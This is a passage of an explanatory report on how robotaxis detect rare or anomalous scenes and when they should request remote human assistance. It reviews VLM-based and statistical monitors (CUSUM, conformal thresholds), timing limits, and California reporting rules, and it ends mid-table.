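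For a robotaxi, some of the scenes that matter most will be missing from the failure data. A few thousand takeovers can show that a car handles a certain kind of left turn badly, but they are unlikely to include a pedestrian trapped under the car after another vehicle hit them, as happened in San Francisco. A failure predictor might still raise an alarm if the scene resembles recorded failures, but nothing in its training makes this likely. Developers can stage or simulate failures to fill the gaps, but only for events they have thought of.

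Kuhn argues that learning from failures complements uncertainty estimates, because problems the estimates miss are later recorded as failures that can be used for training. This works well for mistakes that a safety driver can catch during testing, but it is a poor way to learn about a rare event that first happens with nobody at the wheel. A fleet could cover some of these events by running a novelty monitor alongside the failure predictor, but it would then have to deal with false alarms from both, as in the runway tests.

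The best labels for remote assistance would probably come from the remote centers' own logs. These could show which requests led an agent to give advice that changed what the car did, and which ones the car resolved before anyone answered. A model trained on these outcomes would predict the need for help more directly than one trained on takeovers. It would still learn nothing from cases where a car should have requested help but didn't, unless staff found those cases afterward and added them.

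## Judging unusual scenes with vision-language models

A vision-language model (VLM) takes in images and text and answers in text. It is trained on such a wide range of photographs and writing that it may help with a scene no car in the fleet has encountered. Developers describe the driving task in a prompt, then ask the model whether anything in the scene is unusual and what the car should do. This method works without recordings of failures and, in some designs, without recordings of normal driving.

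The main targets are semantic anomalies, such as the truck carrying traffic lights. A novelty monitor that scores each object separately would probably miss it, since trucks and traffic lights are both familiar. A monitor that scores combinations of objects could raise false alarms. With 100 types of object there are 4,950 possible pairs, and many harmless ones, such as a wheelbarrow beside a bus, may never appear in the training data. A useful monitor has to pick out the odd combinations that matter for driving.

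### Four questions about every object

The monitor that Elhafsi and colleagues tested in 2023 used a language model that could not see images, so another model had to describe the scene to it. Twice a second, the system went through these steps:

1. An object detector turned the camera image into a list of objects with some context, such as a cyclist on the sidewalk.
2. Software put the list into a prompt with worked examples. In one of them, a car might mistake a pedestrian's green balloon for a green light.
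3. For each object, the language model considered whether it was a common sight, whether it could influence the car, whether the car could drive safely near it, and whether it could cause an unsafe maneuver.
4. The model classified the whole scene as normal or anomalous.

The simulated test drives contained 50 anomalies: trucks carrying traffic lights, billboards showing stop signs, and strange objects such as an elephant in the next lane. The table compares the monitor with Mahalanobis distance and with SCOD, which estimates the object detector's epistemic uncertainty.

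| Monitor | Anomalies caught | Normal observations that raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 92% | 22% |
| Language model with a perfect object list | 100% | 8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48% | 21% |
| SCOD | 30% | 7% |

At nearly the same false-alarm rate, the language model caught almost twice as many anomalies as Mahalanobis distance. Its 92% detection rate is less impressive on its own, because a single alarm while the anomaly was in view counted as a catch. If an anomaly stays in view for five seconds, a monitor that raises alarms at random in 22% of observations would also catch it 92% of the time. But the same rule applied to the other two monitors, so the comparison is still informative.

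False alarms were most common at ordinary traffic lights, where they occurred in 46% of observations. Elhafsi and colleagues attribute most of the errors to the object detector, which sometimes described real objects in the simulator as pictures on billboards. With a perfect object list, the false alarm rate at traffic lights fell to 15%.

The language model itself made some of the mistakes. It once dismissed a stop sign on a billboard because the car "should be able to recognize and obey stop signs", but obeying that sign would make the car stop in the wrong place. In another scene, it raised an alarm because a building by the road might block the view. Listing the same objects in a different order reversed both answers. The explanations sounded reasonable in either case, so a remote agent could not rely on them to tell whether an alarm was justified.

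The monitor also flagged only 9% of ordinary perception errors, compared with 80% for SCOD at a similar false-alarm rate. Its language model works from a list of detected objects, which doesn't show whether the detector missed one.

### A fast check before a slow answer

Asking a large model about every frame is slow and expensive. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* describes AESOP, a system that reserves the large model for scenes that a quick novelty check has flagged. It works as follows:

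1. Before deployment, a small language model converts descriptions of normal scenes into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The robot stores them.
2. In operation, the robot embeds each new scene and measures its cosine similarity to the most similar stored scenes.
3. If the similarity is lower than for 95% of the normal scenes, the robot raises an alarm and sends the scene to a large language model.
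4. The large model decides whether to continue or which of several prepared fallbacks to use, such as landing in a field.
5. Until the answer arrives, the planner follows a path from which every fallback available at the time of the alarm is still possible. This usually makes the robot slow down.

Accounting for the large model's delay made the biggest difference. In 500 simulated scenarios with a delivery drone, AESOP always reached the fallback that the model chose. A planner that kept fallbacks available but did not account for the delay succeeded in 23% of the scenarios, and one that looked for a fallback only after the alarm succeeded in 15%.

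The perfect score depends on an assumed maximum delay of 1.5 seconds. In timing tests for a real drone, GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds on average to reason through a scene and GPT-4 took 18.9. The planner can allow for a longer delay, but a car that had to keep several options open for 19 seconds would probably have to drive very slowly or stop.

A remote agent could replace the large model in this design. The planner would then need an upper limit on the agent's response time, which Waymo's published average wait doesn't provide.

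The quick check did well in simulated driving on routes that its stored scenes already covered. Every anomaly in the simulation called for intervention. With perfect object descriptions embedded by Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, the check caught 95% of anomalies and raised false alarms on 5% of normal observations. With CLIP embeddings of the camera images, it caught 86% at the same false-alarm rate. But when the researchers removed the test routes from the stored data, the false-alarm rate with CLIP rose to 57%, because slight visual differences made harmless streets look anomalous. A robotaxi company entering a new city could face the same problem.

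### Half a second per answer

Two years later, a VLM could answer fast enough to check the road continuously. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor that runs once or twice a second beside the driving software and switches the car to a fail-safe system when it detects an anomaly. The researchers used Cosmos-Reason1, an Nvidia model with 7 billion parameters, and limited its answers to one word. On a powerful desktop graphics card, each answer took 0.485 seconds. They report a time of about 25 seconds per frame without their optimizations.

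The evaluation used scripted clips made for practicing the British driving theory test. For each answer, the model received five frames from a five-second window.

| Version | Hazards caught | Normal windows that raised an alarm | Precision | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 77.3% | 46.7% | 37.8% | 0.485 s |
| 8-bit | 75.8% | 45.0% | 38.2% | 0.787 s |
| 4-bit (NF4) | 10.6% | 10.0% | 28.0% | 0.436 s |

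About 27% of the windows contained a hazard, so a monitor that always raised an alarm would have a precision of 27%. The best version did only moderately better. With a new window every two seconds, it would raise 840 false alarms an hour at the same false-alarm rate, although ordinary driving may contain fewer confusing scenes than clips designed to test learners. Runwal and colleagues suggest requiring several alarms in a row before the car reacts, but they did not test this.

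NF4 stores the model's parameters in four bits each to save memory. The compressed model answered only 0.05 seconds faster and missed nine out of ten hazards. Its overall accuracy was still the highest of the three, at 68.7%, because most windows were normal and it rarely raised an alarm. A company that checked only accuracy could mistake the compressed model for an improvement.

The researchers set targets of at least 80% precision and 90% recall. They consider the precision target met, but the 82.8% precision they cite comes from a separate test on still images of damaged roads, where recall was 47%. On video, no version came close to the precision target, and none reached the recall target.

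### Seeing a child without seeing the danger

A child running along a sidewalk may be heading toward a parent or away from one. The movement can look the same, but a careful driver would slow down more for the child running away. In *SENSE-VAD*, Nguyen, Bekit and Yilmaz (2026) built a set of mostly simulated driving videos around such situations, including a dog leaving its owner, a police chase and a person carrying another person. Many have a normal counterpart in the same setting, such as a child walking calmly beside an adult.

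None of the 11 existing video anomaly detectors tested did well. The best had an AUROC of 0.572 per frame, and the six that use vision-language or large language models ranged from 0.396 to 0.508, which is close to chance or worse.

To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues showed 220 frames with an anomaly in progress and 80 normal frames to Qwen3-VL, a VLM with 4 billion parameters. They asked the model four questions about each frame and counted how often the answer reported an anomaly.

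| Question | Anomalous frames flagged | Normal frames flagged |
|---|---|---|
| What are the important objects, and what are they doing? | 79.5% | 81.2% |
| What will each person or vehicle do next? | 27.3% | 42.5% |
| What should the car do now, and why? | 63.6% | 81.2% |
| Is anything dangerous or unusual? | 100% | 100% |

Asking the model directly about danger was useless as an alarm because its answer was always yes. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the model detects the people but fails to interpret the relationship between them, since its output mentions the relevant people about equally often for both kinds of frame.

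The test supports this only in part. The model received single frames, and a human might also be unable to tell from one frame whether a child is running toward a parent or away. A 4-billion-parameter model also represents current VLMs poorly. The result does show that a fluent description of a scene is poor evidence that the model has recognized the danger in it.

### What the scene requires and what the car does

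Instead of asking how unusual a scene is, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, ask whether the car's action suits it. Their monitor has three steps:

1. A VLM watches 2.5 seconds of video that end before the car's decisive action. It chooses what a good driver would do: continue, slow, stop or wait.
2. Software estimates the car's actual motion and describes it in a sentence.
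3. The VLM compares the two under a fixed rule. If the right action was to continue or slow, the car may do either. If it was to stop, the car must have stopped or waited, and if it was to wait, only waiting is acceptable. Anything else is an anomaly.

In the billboard case, a stop sign appeared on a billboard above a highway. The VLM identified the sign as only an image and selected "continue". But the car had slowed from about 45 mph to a stop, so the monitor correctly raised an alarm.

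In the fire-hose case, the car makes the opposite error and keeps driving when it should stop. A pressurized hose lies across the lane at the scene of a fire. The car should wait until someone waves it through, but its software classifies the hose as debris and the car drives over it. If the VLM outputs "stop", the mismatch with the car's action triggers an alarm. If the VLM also classifies the hose as debris and outputs "slow", the rule accepts the car's action and no one is alerted to the mistake.

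The rule can miss a driving error even when the VLM is right. In another scenario, an advertisement on a digital billboard shows a car with glowing brake lights, and the driverless car brakes hard at speed. The right action is to continue, but the rule also accepts slowing, so it would raise no alarm unless the car stopped.

Adejumo and colleagues tested the method on 235 short clips generated by Nvidia's Cosmos 3 video model. For comparison, they also had the same VLM judge the car's behavior directly from the clips in a single step.

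| Method | Anomalies caught (recall) | Normal clips accepted (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | 59 of 110 (0.536) | 116 of 125 (0.928) |
| Expected action, then comparison | 85 of 110 (0.773) | 110 of 125 (0.880) |

The new method caught 26 more anomalies but also raised six more false alarms. The normal clips show correct behavior in odd scenes, so the 12% false-alarm rate per clip is weak evidence of how often false alarms would occur on ordinary streets.

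Adejumo and colleagues report results by type of error only for a variant in which the video shown to the VLM ended at a hand-picked moment in each clip. The VLM caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as stopping for the billboard, but only 19 of 40 failures to react, such as driving over the hose. The prompt may explain part of the difference, since it includes an instruction to distinguish physical hazards from pictures of them. The researchers chose the prompt's wording from more than 30 versions using these same clips, so the VLM would probably do somewhat worse on new scenes.

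This pattern is unfortunate for remote assistance because a timeout may bring help to a car that has stopped needlessly but not to one that keeps driving.

The variant's median time per clip was 46.9 seconds on a data-center processor, and one clip in ten took more than 110 seconds. At 25 mph, a car covers more than 500 meters in 46.9 seconds, so the answer would come far too late for it to brake. The method also judges an action the car has already taken, so an alarm would come after the car had crossed the hose, when it is of little use to the firefighters. Checking the planner's intended path instead could solve this, but the researchers have not tested it.

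Researchers can use generated clips to test dangerous behavior without endangering anyone, but the results can make progress look greater than it is. When Adejumo and colleagues trained the VLM on some of the clips, its accuracy was 93.6% if the test contained variations of scenarios from training, but at most 73.6% if they kept whole groups of scenes out of training.

### A trigger, a filter or a substitute

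A VLM could call a remote agent directly whenever it judged a scene anomalous, but false-alarm rates make this impractical for now. At two observations a second, the 22% false-alarm rate in the 2023 test would produce nearly 1,600 false alarms an hour. Better models have since appeared, and the 2026 tests used fairly small ones, but a test of a larger model would still have to measure false alarms over long stretches of ordinary driving.

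Using the VLM as a filter seems more promising. A monitor that needs less computation would raise the alarm, and the VLM would decide whether to pass it on. In the closest test, from the AESOP study, language models assessed written descriptions of anomalies that an air taxi might meet. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of the hazardous cases and 10% of the harmless ones.

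In the invented example of 10,000 driving windows, the first monitor raised 19 correct alarms and 499 false ones. A filter with GPT-4's error rates would keep about 17 of the correct alarms and 50 of the false ones. Precision would rise from 3.7% to about 25%, but missed scenes would increase from one to about three out of 20. This optimistically assumes that the filter's error rates would hold for driving scenes and for the cases the first monitor got wrong.

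A wrong dismissal is also hard to discover, because the remote center never receives the request. Koopman warns that counting requests can harm safety if there is pressure to minimize them, and a filter would make it easy to lower the count. One precaution would be to let the VLM dismiss alarms only while the car is stopped or moving slowly. Another would be to have staff review a sample of dismissed alarms.

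Operators' statements describe VLMs mainly as part of the driving system. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a "Driving VLM", trained using Google's Gemini, for rare and complex scenes. If a vehicle is burning ahead but the lane is clear, the VLM can prompt the car to turn around or take another route. The post does not mention remote assistance, though one can infer that a good response of this kind could make a call for it unnecessary. Aurora's letter, included in *Company responses to RAO letter* from Senator Markey's office, refers to "triggers sent by a truck in certain scenarios", which could describe almost any method, with or without a VLM.

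Mobileye, which supplies the driving system for Volkswagen's ID. Buzz robotaxis, is more explicit about replacing people. According to Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026), a VLM advises the planner about the scene but does not control the car, and a separate, faster system handles safety. The company presents this as a way to avoid relying on remote humans for every unusual case. Mobileye's *MBLY Q4 2025 Earnings Call* gives the example of a police officer in the road, where the car should wait or take another route. The car could consult a much larger VLM in the cloud, which the company expects to replace a human teleoperator in many cases and eventually to let each teleoperator serve more cars.

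This is a forecast to investors. At the time, Mobileye still expected safety drivers to be removed from the robotaxi fleet of MOIA, a Volkswagen company, later in 2026. Outsiders also cannot check whether VLMs have reduced requests for remote help elsewhere, because they lack the figures that the companies withheld from Senator Markey's office.

Some requests look well suited to a VLM. For example, Waymo's question about which lane a row of cones closes has a short answer, and the car can wait for it. A VLM in the cloud could take several seconds and still be as fast as a human. But the benchmarks described here don't compare VLMs with trained agents on such questions. Human agents also make mistakes, as the one in Austin did by answering "No" about the school bus. A fair test would give VLMs and agents the same recorded requests and count the wrong answers that could have led to danger.

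## Turning a score into a timely request

Suppose a car is traveling at 15 meters per second (about 34 mph) when its monitor first flags an object 60 meters ahead. The car will reach the object in four seconds. If it brakes at 3 meters per second squared, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop, it needs 15²/(2 × 3), or 37.5 meters, to stop. That leaves 22.5 meters, so the car has to start braking within 1.5 seconds. Braking twice as hard would extend this to 2.75 seconds but make a rear-end collision more likely.

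This margin is the alarm's lead time, the time between the alarm and the last moment when a safe reaction is still possible. Any extra frames the monitor waits for use up part of the same 1.5 seconds, as does any conversation with a human.

### Why the car has to act first

Part of the time goes to communication. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to its American centers and 250 to those abroad. If the delay is the same in both directions, a question and its answer spend 0.3 or 0.5 seconds in transit, which leaves the agent 1.2 or 1.0 seconds to decide. The report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office gives worst-case delays of 333 milliseconds for Zoox and 500 for May Mobility. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but notes that neither research nor a federal standard has identified such a limit for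 remote assistance.

The human adds much more delay than the network. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) uses a standard three-level model of situation awareness, in which an operator has to perceive the relevant things in a scene, understand how they fit together and predict what they will do next. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* points out that someone who has just received an alert from a vehicle has to build this picture from scratch, without the sounds and motion that a driver on board would notice. What the person was doing beforehand also matters. In Newcastle University's *Distractions significantly delay remote drivers' reaction time* (2024), a reading task slowed remote drivers' reactions by 5.3 seconds on average. Those participants were driving remotely, but an agent waiting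 for the next request could be just as disengaged.

Schrank, Kaas and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance, situation awareness*, timed a task much closer to remote assistance. Their 37 participants helped a simulated shuttle bus that had stopped at an intersection because it was not receiving the traffic light's signal. They watched the oncoming traffic and pressed a button when they saw a gap large enough for a left turn. They took 23.5 seconds on average, or 28.3 seconds when the display drew boxes around other road users. These times include waiting for a gap, so they overstate how long it takes to understand a scene. The participants were also not professional agents. Still, the shortest time in the reported data is 7.4 seconds, about five times the car's margin.

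Participants who decided faster also caused more collisions. The boxes made decisions slower but safer, and in fog they cut the reported collision rate from 0.41 to 0.11. Schrank and colleagues advise against giving remote assistants time-critical tasks or setting them time limits.

The car therefore has to make itself safe first, and the human can then help decide how to proceed. Interiano describes this as a safety requirement at Aurora, where a truck's safety should not be affected if a specialist fails to respond to its request for any reason. The senator's office objects that such fallbacks assume the vehicle can reach a safe stop without guidance. The objection is fair, but faster agents would do little to address it. If a car cannot stop safely on its own within 1.5 seconds, it is unlikely to get useful advice in that time, and it will not ask for advice at all if it has not recognized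 the danger.

### Waiting for a second opinion from the next frame

A monitor that scores every frame will produce brief spikes, for example from glare or a single bad detection. If it scores ten frames a second and 1% of harmless frames exceed the threshold, it will raise 360 false alarms an hour. A persistence rule ignores short spikes by raising an alarm only after several high scores in a row. If errors in successive frames were independent, requiring three in a row would reduce false alarms to about one every 28 hours.

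Errors in successive frames are rarely independent, though. A billboard that triggers a false high score now will probably trigger another a tenth of a second later. If each false high score has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the same 360 frames form about 36 runs an hour, and 29 of them last at least three frames, so the rule removes only a fifth of the false alarms. Runwal and colleagues suggest that their vision-language monitor could wait for several alarms in a row, but correlated errors may limit how much that helps.

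Waiting for three high scores in a row adds only 0.2 seconds if the monitor checks ten frames a second, but a full second if it checks two, which is most of the car's margin. The rule also starts again after one low score, so a pattern of two high, one low and two high never raises an alarm. Requiring three high scores out of five would catch that pattern.

### Adding up weak evidence with CUSUM

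Persistence rules treat a score just above the threshold like an extreme one. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from the 1950s that takes the size of each score into account by keeping a running total:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + evidence(t))

The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a limit. The evidence is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new observation's probability under abnormal conditions to its probability under normal ones. It is positive when the observation fits abnormal conditions better.

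Suppose the monitor measures how far other vehicles end up from their predicted positions. The error averages 1 meter in normal conditions and 2 meters in abnormal ones, and in both cases it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 meter. The logarithm then simplifies to the error minus 1.5. The limit in this example is 3.

| Step | Error (m) | Evidence | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0 |
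| 2 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 (alarm) |

The largest error here, 2.9 meters, is less than two standard deviations above the normal average, but four moderately high errors in a row are enough to trigger an alarm. The zero in the formula stops S from going negative. Without it, an hour of good predictions would build up a large negative total, which high errors would have to cancel before the monitor could react to a change.

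Such a method is judged by its detection delay, the time from the change to the alarm, and its mean time to false alarm, the average time until an alarm when nothing has changed. In the example, the delay is four steps if conditions changed at step 4. Raising the limit b increases both measures, but the delay grows only in proportion to b, while the mean time to false alarm is at least e^b steps. In the example, S rises by 0.5 per step on average after a change, so a limit of 6.9 gives a delay of about 14 steps and a mean time to false alarm of at least about 1,000 steps. Doubling the limit to 13.8 doubles the delay to about 28 steps but raises the lower bound on the mean time to false alarm to about a million steps.

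At ten steps a second, that increases the time between false alarms from under two minutes to about 28 hours, but it also increases the delay from 1.4 seconds to 2.8. Statisticians have proved that no method has a shorter worst-case average delay for the same false-alarm limit, if the observations are independent and both distributions are known. So even the best method may need more time than the car has if each observation provides little evidence.

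Designers usually won't know in advance how large abnormal errors will be, and a wrong guess can keep the method from working. If they expect an abnormal average of 5 meters in the example, the evidence from each error becomes 4 × error − 12. Errors of 2 meters then count as strong evidence that everything is normal, and S stays near zero. Designers should assume the smallest change that matters, because larger changes will still push S upward.

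### Tests on trajectory prediction

In *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024, revised 2025), Guo, Banerjee and colleagues applied CUSUM to errors in predicting where nearby vehicles will go. They used two prediction models and three sets of recorded traffic. To create abnormal scenes, they slightly altered one point in another vehicle's past path, keeping the path physically plausible. These changes raised the average position error by 149%.

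The table gives the delay on ApolloScape, one of the three datasets, with every method tuned to the same mean time to false alarm.

| Method | Delay (observations) |
|---|---|
| CUSUM, both error distributions known | 3 |
| CUSUM, abnormal distribution approximated | 5 |
| CUSUM, both distributions approximated | 8 |
| Z-score | 15 |
| Chi-square | 50 |

The Z-score method is a weak baseline for this purpose because it compares each error with a moving average of recent errors, so a lasting change soon becomes part of the average. The delay of three observations also depends on knowing the distribution of errors after the change, which is realistic only when the researchers make the change themselves.

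In a longer example, the researchers introduced the change at step 490, and CUSUM, with a limit of 7, raised an alarm at step 504. That limit guarantees a mean time to false alarm of only about 1,100 steps, although the actual mean may be longer. If a step lasted half a second, the alarm would come seven seconds after the change, and the guaranteed mean time to false alarm would be about nine minutes.

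The reported delays don't appear to include the time spent waiting to see how wrong a prediction was. The car can measure the error only after the other vehicle has moved, so the full error of a three-second prediction isn't available until three seconds after the prediction is made. A monitor could shorten this wait by checking only the first half second of each prediction, but the errors would be smaller and harder to tell from noise.

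Guo and Su (2026) address a different weakness in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*. Prediction errors switch between a low and a high level even in normal driving, and plain CUSUM can mistake a normal switch for a change. For example, a crowded crossing is harder to predict than a line of cars on a freeway. Their detector collects 50 errors at a time, compares pairs of successive errors with the pairs seen in training, and adds up the differences as CUSUM does. It can therefore also react when the pattern of switching becomes unusual.

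The new detector cut the delay by 15–35% compared with earlier sequential methods at a similar mean time to false alarm. Its FPR95 was 24% on freeway recordings (36% for the best earlier method), 31% on mixed city traffic (43%) and 39% on dense city traffic (51%). The paper does not specify whether these rates are per step or per block of 50. Its delays are also hard to interpret, because it reports an average of 17.5 time steps for a detector that updates its total only every 50. When the researchers assumed the abnormal distribution was unknown, a CUSUM designed for the smallest relevant change did just as well as the new detector, with a delay of 16.4 compared with 16.7.

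Even at ten steps a second, a block of 50 takes five seconds to fill. Such a detector is too slow to trigger braking for an object 60 meters ahead. It is better suited to detecting that the car's predictions have become unreliable in a snowy district, where slowing down or asking a remote operator whether to continue still makes sense a minute later.

### Choosing the threshold by rank

CUSUM's guarantee requires a model of normal errors. Conformal calibration requires only a set of normal cases and their scores, and it works with any monitor. To limit false alarms to a share α, developers follow three steps:

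1. Run the monitor on n harmless cases that they did not use to train it.
2. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest.
3. Use the score at rank k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. The monitor raises an alarm for any higher score.

With 999 cases and a target of 1%, k is 0.99 × 1,000 = 990, so the threshold is the 990th smallest score. If a new harmless case is of the same kind as the other 999, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. Only a case in the last ten places raises an alarm, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 1%.

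The "n + 1" matters when there are few cases. With 20 cases and a target of 5%, the rule selects the highest score. Using the 19th score, which is 95% of the way up the list, would give an expected false-alarm rate of 2/21, or 9.5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, sets its cutoff without the "n + 1" and so describes its error level as approximate.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets that developers might have collected. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) found that many individual thresholds missed the target even though the average met it. With 999 cases and a 1% target, the true rate exceeds 1% nearly half the time, though usually not by much. The paper recommends PAC-Bayes instead, which lets developers limit the risk of a bad threshold to a level they choose.

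A case can be a frame, a run or a whole trip, and the guarantee applies only to the unit that developers calibrate on. With a 1% false-alarm rate per frame, about 63% of 100-frame runs would have at least one false alarm if the frames were independent. To control the rate per run, *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) smooths a robot's scores over 50 samples, giving recent ones more weight, and calibrates on the highest smoothed score of each run. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) also limits false alarms per run but uses a threshold that changes over the course of a task. Such a threshold suits a robot arm that repeats the same movements better than a taxi ride, which has no fixed sequence of stages.

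Even a 1% false-alarm rate per trip is high for a large fleet. Waymo provides more than 400,000 rides a week, so about 4,000 of them would have a false alarm. Limiting false alarms to roughly one a week would take far more data. The fleet drives over four million miles a week, so if each mile is a case, the target is about one false alarm per four million cases. The rank rule would then need about four million harmless cases, because with fewer, the required rank would exceed the number of scores.

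Waymo could record that many miles in a week, but the threshold would be the highest score among them. One mile that was strange but harmless, or in which the car needed help and nobody noticed, could set the threshold so high that the monitor misses most real problems. Developers would also have to repeat the process whenever an update changed the scores.

### When the guarantee lapses

The rank argument assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. Ten thousand frames from one sunny afternoon are not exchangeable with a frame from a January night. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* acknowledges that the guarantee does not strictly hold in deployment, because a robot's successive measurements are correlated and because worn hardware, drifting sensors and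 changed surroundings shift the data.

The false-alarm rate of AESOP's quick novelty check rose more than tenfold on routes missing from its stored scenes, and conformal calibration would not have prevented this. A company can recalibrate after entering a new city, but it will have little local data in the first weeks, when it probably needs the monitor most.

### False alarms and misses need different data

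A threshold based on harmless cases limits false alarms but does not limit misses. A monitor that outputs random numbers would meet a 1% limit on false alarms and still miss 99% of the scenes in which the car needs help.

To limit misses, developers have to apply the rank rule to cases that needed an alarm. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021) does this for warning systems, keeping the share of situations that call for an alert but don't get one below a chosen level. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) collects states that a human marked as errors and uses the rule to set how close a new state must be to one of them to raise an alert. With 99 error states, it can limit misses to 1%, but a stricter limit widens the alert region and can cause more false alarms. Random scores would also meet the 1% limit, but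 they would raise an alarm in 99% of harmless cases.

Exchangeability is also much harder to defend here. Harmless miles in March probably resemble harmless miles in April, but past emergencies may look nothing like the next one.

Combining two monitors can reduce false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calibrates one score for unusual observations and another for uncertain actions, and raises an alarm only if both exceed their thresholds. The combination cannot raise more false alarms than either score alone, so the bound on false alarms still holds. In the robot tests, it caught 91% of failures. A more permissive variant predicted every failure but very often raised false alarms. The stricter version suits calls to a remote center, while one high score may be enough for the vehicle to ease off the accelerator.

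### From alarm to request

No operator has published its full sequence from alarm to request. The braking arithmetic and the companies' own descriptions suggest one like this:

1. The car rechecks the scene for a few frames and compares its sensors, as long as it can still stop comfortably.
2. If the doubt remains, it slows down.
3. If it has not resolved the doubt by the last moment for comfortable braking, it stops, out of traffic if possible.
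4. It asks a remote agent a specific question and keeps reassessing the scene.
5. If the scene clears, it withdraws the request and drives on.

Slowing down gives the car more time to recheck. If the car in the opening example holds its speed for one second, it has 0.5 seconds left before it must brake. If it slows gently during that second, at 1 meter per second squared, it has 0.9 seconds left. Slowing also does little harm if the alarm was false, whereas a needless request takes up an agent's time, so it makes sense to slow at a lower score than the one that triggers a call. Guo, Banerjee and colleagues list a tiered alarm with several thresholds as future work.

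The car can also request help before it has stopped. Braking from 15 meters per second at 3 meters per second squared takes five seconds, and an agent who connects when braking begins can use that time to study the scene. But asking early means that more requests will turn out to be unnecessary before anyone answers. Motional's cars typically stop before requesting help. Waymo's cars resolve most of their requests before an agent replies, which is consistent with asking early.

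The car needs a separate rule for withdrawing a request. If it used the same threshold to open and withdraw requests, a score hovering around that threshold would open and close them every few frames. Requiring the score to stay below a lower threshold for a few seconds before withdrawal would prevent this. This rule is harder to apply to CUSUM because S can stay high for some time after conditions return to normal, but a second running total could add up the evidence of that return.

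After a possible collision, the request for help should stay open until a human has checked, even if the score is low. In a case like the Cruise crash, a score based on the car's own perception could return to normal while someone is still trapped underneath.

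## How well rare scenes are caught on real roads

On a public road, a car that detects a problem also has to ask for help early enough, and the agent's answer has to be useful. Suppose a fleet meets 100 scenes in which its cars need help. The monitors flag 90 of them, 80 of those alarms lead to a request, 72 of the requests leave enough time, and agents answer 68 of these correctly. The monitors' recall is 90%, but the fleet's field recall, the share of scenes in which every step worked, is 68%.

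Seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey how often their remote staff step in, and they did not give him a figure for field recall either. In a letter to NHTSA, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, Markey (2026) called the industry "deeply opaque about its reliance on human operators". But a count of requests would not have revealed field recall, because it leaves out the scenes in which a car should have asked for help and didn't.

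### What companies have to report

Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, but the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found no federal standards for remote assistance. California requires more. According to California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) no longer has companies report disengagements. They now report mileage, certain system failures and immobilizations, in which a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, on site or remotely.

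A stop does not count as an immobilization if the car asks an agent for advice and uses it to drive on. Each report must list what the company tried before someone moved the car, so the reports may include some failed attempts at remote help.

The DMV also collects reports of hard braking. Companies have to name the type of object that triggered the braking, so the reports could reveal hazards that a car recognized late. But the rule covers only vehicles on a testing permit, driving on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company applying to start commercial service to submit the previous year's braking events.

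A second state agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, regulates robotaxis as a passenger service. Its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) introduced reports on "stoppage events". According to Waymo's filing to the commission (2026), a stoppage event is a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside assistance. Waymo's average wait for advice is only seconds, so a typical request would end too soon to count.

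Waymo also points out that, unless an expert reviews each stop, it is not always possible to be certain that the car needed the help it received. So even a complete log of requests would not show which ones were necessary. The company disclosed its number of stoppages during the San Francisco blackout but maintained its claim that such data is confidential.

Newer measures deal with other matters, as far as their published outlines show. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed follow-up, covers exemptions, permits, airports and other topics, but has no section on remote requests. A state bill on autonomous vehicles became law on September 30, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026). Before the signing, a press release from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese, *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous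 Vehicles*, listed a requirement that remote drivers work in the United States and hold a US license.

A car that drives through a hazard without asking for help, getting stuck or crashing would not appear in the immobilization, stoppage or crash reports. Outsiders will notice some of these cases, but probably not many. The DMV used to rely on social media and the news to learn even about cars stuck in traffic, which are hard to overlook. San Francisco told the commission that the city's records "cannot provide a comprehensive view" of how driverless cars affected its emergency services during the blackout.

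### Which step failed in four cases

Reports on individual incidents show more than the statistics do, although they often leave out whether the car asked for help.

| Case | Did the car recognize the hazard? | Did it ask? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
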